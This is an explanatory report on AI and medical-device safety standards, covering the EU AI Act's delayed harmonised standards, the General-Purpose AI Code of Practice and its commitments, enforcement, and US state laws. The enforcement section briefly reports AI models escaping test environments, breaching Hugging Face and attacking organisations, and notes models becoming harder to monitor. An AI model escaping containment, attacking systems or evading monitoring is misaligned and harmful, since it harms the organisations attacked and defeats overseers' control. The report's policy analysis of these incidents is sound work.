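Researchers were able to study workplace certification because injuries are common and employers, certified or not, count them under the same rules. There is no comparable data on software failures in medical devices.

In its 2007 report, *Software for Dependable Systems*, a committee of the US National Academies found too little data on software failures, and on which development methods prevent them, to judge how well those methods work. It recommended that developers state explicitly what their software must do to be dependable and provide evidence that it does so. This resembles the safety assurance case that the FDA later requested for infusion pumps. The committee still thought a disciplined process was necessary, largely because without one the evidence may not apply to the software that is released.

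In 2015, the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined how to test the standards themselves in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report on a workshop held the year before. They argued that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to assess the result. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but that alone does not show how much its standards contributed, because aviation also has experienced engineers, thorough accident investigations and customers who care a great deal about avoiding crashes.

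The most convincing test of IEC 62304 would be a randomised trial. Researchers could ask many teams to write the same pump software, assign half of them at random to follow the standard, and have independent testers count the dangerous faults. Random assignment would remove the selection problem, but the cost would be enormous. If the standard deviation of the number of faults per team were as large as the average, the researchers would need about 400 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 60 to detect a reduction by half. Experienced engineers in the other group would also do much of what IEC 62304 requires without being told, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

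No such controlled test of IEC 62304 or ISO 14971 appears to have been published since, so the claim that these standards reduce harm still rests mainly on engineering judgement.

Smaller experiments would be affordable. Researchers could plant known faults in a set of design documents and see whether reviewers who follow the standard find more of them than reviewers who do not. They could also give 20 assessors the same ten risk management files and count how often they agree. This would show which requirements different assessors interpret in the same way, though not whether the standards save lives. The team revising IEC 62304 could try it on the new annex about "unlikely" harm before the final ballot, while they can still change the wording.

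## The European standards for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act uses standards much as the EU's medical device laws do. The Act sets essential requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a company that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to conform to them. The European Commission explains that public authorities must then prove that the company's system falls short.

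CEN and CENELEC created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. By late 2026 the European Commission had cited one of the committee's standards.

### Two missed deadlines

The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which matched the final text of the Act and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. Their committee missed that deadline too. The new request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it before the work is finished.

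The request covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Where applicable, the standards must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for compliance, which comes close to asking the committee to encode the requirements.

JTC 21 told national officials that the standards were delayed because they were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* also describes heated disputes over working methods and who could take part.

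In another post, Smith says a deeper problem is that the Commission wants standards in areas where there is no state of the art. The Commission's request defines "state of the art" as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include the latest experimental research. JTC 21 has far less settled practice to write down than the committee behind IEC 60601-1, which could draw on how laboratories already measured leakage current.

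The Commission's checks also took time. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed so many improvements that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission now assesses each requested standard before the public enquiry, when anyone can comment. These early checks should prevent late rejections, but they also mean the Commission has influenced the text before the public sees it.

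JTC 21 isn't especially slow compared with other standards efforts. The revision of IEC 62304 has taken far longer, and Smith notes that the cement industry has waited more than a decade for a revised standard. The difference is that the AI Act already had a compliance date for companies.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they told it to form small drafting groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The rest of each working group would then receive the text for information and final comments.

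A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of the national bodies. The exceptional rules also allow a draft with a positive result in the enquiry to skip the vote and go straight to publication. CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

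Some experts objected. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, the committee's chair then wrote an implementation plan to take their concerns into account. The newsletter does not spell out the concerns, but a standard could be published with a known flaw. For example, a consumer group might notice during the enquiry that a draft lets companies test hiring software only on their existing staff. If the national bodies approved the draft anyway, companies could claim the presumption of conformity under the published standard until a new version replaced it.

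The small groups may also represent fewer interests than the committee as a whole, because an expert whose employer pays for the work can more easily be "already active" than a volunteer from a charity. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The committee's November 2025 calendar still included time-limited rounds for resolving comments, so the committee may not use the shortcut for every draft.

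### The law waits for the standards

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support were available. This would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance, but it would also have let a slow standards committee delay a law passed by the European Parliament.

The final amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June 2026. The amendment moved the rules for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as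 one reason for the postponement.

Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements and carry the same presumption of conformity. It may do so if the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, provided that it has cited no suitable standard and expects none within a reasonable time. CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications. It preferred to support the committee and perhaps issue guidance, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

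Commission officials would face the same gaps in knowledge as the committee, which is one reason to hesitate. Hiring software has no equivalent of the blood samples that made common specifications for HIV tests feasible, because someone would first have to decide which applicants the software should have chosen.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in 2023, already set requirements for how an organisation governs its AI, and a certifier can audit the organisation against them. The Commission examined the standard and ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management requirements. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

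An example with invented figures shows why the meaning of risk matters. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 2,000 qualified older applicants a year. Few of them learn why, so only two sue, and each case costs the company €50,000. The yearly risk to the company is €100,000. If repairing the software costs €1 million, a manager who considers only the company's risk could reasonably decide not to repair it. Under the AI Act, the company has to consider the harm to all 2,000 applicants, whether or not they sue.

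ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how AI systems could affect individuals and society. But it considers risk in relation to the organisation's objectives, while the Act considers the probability and severity of harm.

ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, shows the same problem more clearly. It applies the general risk standard ISO 31000 to AI and shares its definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition the medical device sector refused to adopt. It is also only guidance, so a company can't be certified against it. The Commission's published ruling concerns ISO/IEC 42001, but its reasoning about risk also applies to ISO/IEC 23894.

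An AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown an outside auditor that it has a policy on AI, has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. The studies of workplace safety certificates suggest that this has some value. But an AI company may lose little when its system harms a stranger, so it has less reason than an employer to do more than the paperwork.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, accurate or fair, because the auditor examines the management system and does not have to test the model. The certificate may also cover only part of the company's business, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC put ISO/IEC 42001 out for adoption as a European standard in November 2025, which could cause confusion because adoption alone does not give a standard legal effect.

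### The first cited standard

JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286, for the Act. The working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal. This was about a year after the working group's agreement, a much shorter wait than for the third edition of ISO 14971.

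EN 18286 specifies how companies that provide AI systems should set up, maintain and improve a quality management system. It plays a similar role to ISO 13485 for medical devices. An assessor can check whether a company has a procedure for handling complaints about its hiring software, but the standard does not set a limit on how many bad rankings the software may produce.

Like ISO 14971, the standard regulates the company more than the product. The Commission's checklist discourages this approach, but the Commission could still cite the standard because Article 17 of the Act itself requires a quality management system. The working group also had fewer reasons to disagree, since the standard requires companies to organise their work and does not rule out any particular system.

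### The draft on risk management

The draft closest to ISO 14971 is prEN 18228, on AI risk management. Its working group dealt with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text in late 2025. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. The German enquiry on the bilingual version ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

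Under the scope clause, which DIN also publishes, providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The clause also states that the draft is not for managing risks faced by organisations, which rules out the approach of ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission requires the standard to cover everything in Article 9 of the AI Act, so the article gives a good idea of the rest of the standard. The table compares the article with ISO 14971. The entry on acceptable risk comes from the draft standard's scope, and the definition of risk is in both the Act and the Commission's request.

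| Subject | ISO 14971 | AI Act and draft prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same |
| What can be harmed | People's health, property, the environment | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Starting point | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | The same |
| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer sets the criteria | The provider sets the criteria |
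| Order of measures | Safe design, then protective measures, then information and training | The same |
| How far to reduce risk by design | Depends on the manufacturer's policy and local law | As far as technically feasible |
| Benefits | The manufacturer weighs them against the total remaining risk | Article 9 has no such step |
| Testing | Check that each protective measure works | Test the system against measures and thresholds fixed beforehand |
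| After sale | Collect information and reopen the analysis if necessary | The same |

Most of the process would be familiar to a pump maker. The provider must fix thresholds beforehand, but it chooses which thresholds are appropriate to the system's purpose. Two companies could sell equally accurate hiring software, and one could pass its own test while the other failed because they had set different thresholds, as with the two pump manufacturers.

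The phrase "as far as technically feasible" could reopen the dispute between device makers and the Commission over whether manufacturers may consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. An AI provider can nearly always collect more data or run another test. Article 9 does not mention cost, and the draft's published scope does not specify when a provider may stop collecting and testing.

To save time, the working group also set aside a catalogue of AI risks from earlier contributions, and planned to return to it in 2026, according to ETUC's December 2025 issue. A compulsory catalogue might have made the standard easier to check, because an assessor could ask whether the provider had considered each risk on the list. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public information site on standards, lists a technical report with a risk checklist among the committee's current projects. Technical reports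 do not set requirements, so providers could probably ignore the checklist.

### Fundamental rights in a risk calculation

The largest difference from ISO 14971 is that fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, are included. Harms in the device standard have a fairly clear order of severity, from a bruise to death. But no agreed scale exists for deciding whether it is worse to reject someone because of her age or to record her private conversations.

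The people an AI system puts at risk are often not the ones who benefit from it. A patient accepts the risk of an artificial heart valve because it may save her life. But when hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses a chance at a job while the employer still saves time. This is a good reason for Article 9 to omit the step in which a device maker weighs risk against benefit, though the omission leaves providers with less guidance on when a remaining risk is acceptable.

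Measuring discrimination exactly does not solve the problem. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs, and 300 of the women and 500 of the men meet the stated requirements. The software invites 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 300 | 500 |
| Invited | 240 | 400 |
| Share of qualified applicants invited | 80% | 80% |
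| Share of all applicants invited | 24% | 40% |

An assessor who compares only qualified applicants finds that women and men are equally likely to get an interview, while one who compares all applicants finds that men are much more likely to get one. To equalise the rates among all applicants with the same 640 invitations, the employer would have to invite 320 women, 20 more than meet the requirements, and turn away at least 180 qualified men. Both assessors' calculations are correct, and which figure matters depends partly on whether the job requirements are fair. A requirement of ten years of work without a career break, for example, might be unfair.

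A standard could encode either measure, since a laboratory can repeat the calculation. Choosing between them is harder because it requires deciding what equal treatment means. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on bias that sets out concepts, measures and requirements. According to ETUC, it includes bias that is unwanted by the provider and the organisation using the system "according to their specification". If the final text keeps that approach, the companies will again make much of the choice.

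### Drafts that could settle more

Some of the committee's other projects contain more of what assessors need. A draft on logging, which ISO and the IEC are leading, specifies which events an AI system should record and how to structure the records. An assessor can trigger an event and check whether it appears in the log. Other drafts describe ways to evaluate systems that interpret images or language, statistical methods for testing whether neural networks are robust, and metrics for judging whether a dataset is representative and complete.

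These are mainly test methods, and some give the provider guidance on choosing among several methods. They will help laboratories compare products even without a passing score. The Commission did not ask for a general passing score. Under its request, providers must select, declare and measure their own accuracy levels, although the committee may define levels for particular kinds of system where justified. Face recognition is a plausible candidate, because a laboratory can test a system on photographs of known people and count the errors.

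As of October 2026, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The request does not cover general-purpose models, for which the Commission relies on a code of practice.

### Who writes the standards

JTC 21 is unusually large. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, along with observers from Japan and Canada. They included representatives of consumers, trade unions, small businesses, and groups such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights charity 5Rights. This is a much wider range of groups than on the American committees for medical software.

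It is harder to establish who dominates the work. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group said the work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", and wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

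The Commission replied by citing a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, and said that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the results are on an internal platform that the public cannot access, and the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics of its own.

Both claims could be true, depending on how each side counts consultants. A committee of 100 might have 40 members from companies, 20 self-employed consultants, and 40 members from universities, public authorities and civil society. A critic who groups the consultants with industry counts a corporate majority of 60. If the consultants describe themselves as independent in a survey, the other side can count 60 members from outside industry. Determining which description is more accurate would require the consultants' client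 lists.

Outsiders cannot easily check which companies the committee's experts work for, because the official list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about each other's identity or affiliation. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting but said that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing minutes widely.

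Headcounts can also mislead because a few people can have a large influence. Small Business Standards (SBS), which receives EU funding to represent small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This gives a voice to companies that big technology firms might otherwise crowd out, but some small firms also sell high-risk AI and would benefit from lenient rules. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS mostly just monitors the work.

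The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to publishing members' affiliations. AAMI has printed its committee members' employers in American device standards for more than twenty years, and manufacturers have continued to take part. The Commission's only comment on publishing affiliations was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

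### The Ombudsman's decision

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened her inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. She concluded in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more.

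The European Ombudsman also suggested greater openness and encouraged the Commission to use its influence over the standards bodies. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days after the decision, put this part of it in the headline.

Good evidence supported her finding on review. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work, and the cybersecurity draft shows that they are willing to demand changes. But the Commission says it holds no documents showing whom the experts work for, so it is harder to see how it can judge the balance of interests. The decision also addresses only whether the Commission behaved properly, not whether private bodies should be writing these standards at all.

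### Should a private committee decide questions of rights?

Court rulings treat cited harmonised standards as part of EU law. A legal paper commissioned by Corporate Europe Observatory argues that the people who write these standards must therefore follow the principles that govern other lawmaking, especially transparency and the public's right to participate. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that work largely behind closed doors.

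The argument has more force for AI than for infusion pumps. Engineers on a device committee can test how to measure a leakage current, but European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the AI standards also involve "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people's rights should receive. The choice between the two measures of discrimination is one of these, and expertise in software does not qualify someone to make it on behalf of all job applicants.

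The Commission mainly answers that elected legislators have already made the important choices in the Act, and that it will refuse to cite a standard that departs from them. This works when the Act is clear, but Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without defining the word, so the Commission has little to compare a draft standard with.

The right of member states and the European Parliament to object formally, which the Commission also cites, is a weak safeguard in practice. Job applicants and charities cannot start the objection procedure, and Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) reports that the EU's own evaluation found it lengthy, complex and inefficient.

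Another defence is that standards are voluntary, so a company can show in some other way that it complies with the law. Anjinho questioned how much this matters, since following the standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. She is probably right about small companies without legal departments. Rejected job applicants have no say in which standard an employer's software follows.

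Defenders of the risk management draft could also reply that the committee has not decided how much discrimination is acceptable, because it has set no limits. This answers the complaint that a private committee is making law about rights, but only by leaving the decision to each company that sells a system. A company has even less claim than the committee to make that decision, and it has a financial interest in the result.

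Legislators could take back some of these decisions without writing test methods themselves. For hiring software, they could choose the measure of discrimination and the largest acceptable difference, and leave JTC 21 to specify the data and the calculation. The Commission could do something similar through common specifications if it found that the finished standards did too little to protect rights. Both have so far avoided setting a limit, which they would have to defend in public.

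## The rules for frontier AI written outside the standards bodies

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. The AI Act has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The Commission had independent experts write a code of practice for general-purpose models.

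The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second (invented but realistic figures) would reach that total in about 29 days.

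This is a numerical limit, so two assessors with the developer's computing records could agree on whether a model exceeds it. But it only determines which models need attention, not which are safe, and it quickly becomes outdated. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it or add other criteria.

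### A code written in a year

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed 13 experts to lead the drafting. The process began in July 2024 and had more than 1,400 participants. The OECD lists AI developers, academics, civil society groups, national authorities and standards bodies among them. The experts held three rounds of consultation, with over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

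Nine of the 13 experts who drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice wrote its Safety and Security chapter. They worked in groups on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, chaired by the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The European Commission announced the final text on 10 July 2025 (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that it had been due in May and came out three weeks before the legal duties began.

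| | Code of practice | JTC 21's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | 13 experts appointed by the AI Office | Working groups of experts appointed mainly by national standards bodies |
| Participation | More than 1,400 people over the whole process | About 200 registered for one meeting in November 2025 |
| Who approves it | The Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives | National bodies, then the Commission |
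| Time taken | About 12 months | 41 months from the Commission's first request to the first citation |
| What outsiders can learn about the authors | Their names, printed on the cover | Which national body appointed each expert, but not the employer |

The code was written faster mainly because the experts could finish it without the participants' agreement. A large industry could argue against a draft but could not hold it up, as it could in a standards committee. The higher number of participants doesn't mean that each had more influence, because the experts could also decide not to follow a charity's comments.

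Large developers had another kind of leverage, because the code is voluntary and would have been worth little if none of them had signed. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final version has ten. Some commitments may have been merged, so the count alone does not show that industry weakened the text. The third draft also said not to expect key performance indicators in the final version. Such indicators might have given assessors figures to check.

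### Who signed

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta still has to comply with the Act.

By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Many signatories are small firms, and the safety chapter applies to them only if they provide one of the most advanced models.

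### What the safety chapter requires

A device maker would find much of the chapter familiar (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The table compares the chapter's ten commitments with their nearest equivalents in the medical device standards.

| Commitment | What the company must do | Nearest equivalent for devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write down how it assesses and controls systemic risks, and review this at least yearly | Risk policy and risk management plan |
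| 2. Identification | Consider four named risks and look for others | Hazard identification |
| 3. Analysis | Evaluate the model, work out how harm could happen, estimate its probability and severity | Risk estimation |
| 4. Acceptance | Set criteria, and go ahead only if the risks meet them | Criteria for acceptable risk, and evaluation against them |
| 5. Safeguards | Add protections that withstand deliberate attempts to get round them | Risk control |
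| 6. Security | Protect the model from theft and unauthorised release | IEC 81001-5-1, on security in health software |
| 7. Model report | Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable | Risk management report |
| 8. Responsibilities | Decide who manages, monitors, oversees and checks the handling of risk | Top management's duties under ISO 14971 |
| 9. Incidents | Track serious incidents and report them by fixed deadlines | Information collected after sale |
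| 10. Records | Keep documents on the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years | Risk management file |

The four named risks are:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

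Every company has to assess these four risks, whatever other risks it identifies. ISO 14971 has no such compulsory list, and JTC 21 set aside its own catalogue of AI risks to save time.

The chapter is also more specific than ISO 14971 about who manages risk. A senior manager who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development if the company wants the AI Office to presume it has met that part of the commitment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these roles with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist.

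Some duties include specific figures. A company must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The security commitment requires protection against outside attackers. The glossary describes non-state outside attackers as comparable to a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For each relevant evaluation, the model report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs.

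Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. This includes a version with the fewest safeguards, if the company has one. A company can't retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith, and can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days. The device standards have no comparable rules, and under ISO 14971 a pump maker can do all its own testing.

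### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Under the fourth commitment, the company itself defines "risk tiers", levels of danger described mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and explains why they keep the risk acceptable. The chapter doesn't define "acceptable", and risk estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate".

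For example, suppose two developers each have a model that breaks into a simulated company network in 30 of 100 attempts. Developer A's framework calls for extra safeguards at 50 successes, and Developer B's calls for them at 10. A can release its model with ordinary safeguards, but B must first add protections or restrict who can use it. B's framework must also define a higher tier, which its model has not reached. Both frameworks could meet the commitment, just as both pump makers could conform to ISO 14971.

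The chapter narrows the gap a little by requiring a safety margin. Suppose A's testers think a skilled user with better tools could raise the model's score from 30 to 45. With a margin of 10, the figure becomes 55, and A has to treat the tier as reached. But the chapter only requires an "appropriate" margin, so A could use a margin of 4 and still release the model.

The AI Office is better placed than most device assessors to notice such differences, because it receives each company's framework unredacted and supervises few enough companies to compare their limits side by side. However, it does not approve models before release, whereas the FDA reviews a new infusion pump before hospitals can buy it. A company must normally hand over the model report by the day the model goes on sale, and can send part of it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting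 in good faith.

The Commission's request to JTC 21 uses "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, while the code uses it to mean the forefront of research, beyond best practice. The code requires companies to use evaluation methods of at least that quality. This definition lets the code stay current in a field with little settled practice, but it also gives assessors more room to disagree about where the forefront is.

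### Legal standing

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for companies to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it get a simpler process, in which the AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments.

This is weaker than a presumption of conformity. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards carry the presumption, and that as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. If it did, the code could accommodate them, because companies may be able to rely on international standards that address the same matters.

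The code is easier to change than a standard. The AI Office must review it at least every two years, while an ISO committee has up to five years to review a new standard. The chairs also wanted a way to make emergency updates in very rare cases, but the Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Companies have had to comply with the duties since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, fine companies and have a model taken off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

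The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

By then it had two serious incidents to deal with. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Both companies had signed the code, which requires them to report serious breaches within five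 days. Either the EU had received no such report before the blog post, or Benifei did not know of it.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

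In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened a formal one by 6 December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January.

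The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code partly supports that reading, because its signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission has always said that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. If the exemption applies, a company could have broken its promises under the code without breaking the law.

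The first case may therefore be decided on what the Act covers, without a ruling on whether the companies had accepted too much risk. Such a ruling would be valuable because it would be the first public indication of how much risk the AI Office considers acceptable.

An even more basic problem is checking what companies report. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. When the chairs published the code, they had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still facing criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

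### American state laws that refer to standards

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the EU's safety chapter might influence expectations elsewhere. Two months later California passed a law with a similar design, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took about nine months from introduction to the governor's signature and came into force in January 2026. Those nine months don't include the stricter bill the governor vetoed in 2024 or the advice he then sought from a group of experts.

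SB 53's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards, so this duty will have little effect until suitable standards exist.

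ISO 14971 treats risk as a combination of severity and probability, and the law sets a number only for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law otherwise leaves probability to the developer, which also chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

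California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published frameworks. The threat of a fine makes these commitments more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A company can more easily argue that its testing was "appropriate" than excuse missing an exact test score it had committed to.

New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with agreed changes that brought it closer to California's. It was due to take effect in January 2027. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

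### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, could supply some of the missing standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. Like ISO 14971, it describes a process but does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

In June 2025 the government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST has also tried to shorten committee work with "zero drafts". It collects comments from anyone interested, writes a first text and hands it to a standards body to develop. This could save a committee months of early drafting, but the committee would still have to go through the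 later rounds of comments and votes, which badly delayed IEC 62304.

In April 2025 the European standards body ETSI published a specification on the security of AI models and systems. It covers cybersecurity for AI in general, so it could support the code's sixth commitment but could not help decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

The developers have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes reports on how its members evaluate models and write safety frameworks, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses. It can work quickly because everyone knows the subject and few people have to agree. Consumer groups, trade unions and regulators are not members, so the forum represents fewer interests than even the American device committees, which had a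 co-chair from the FDA.

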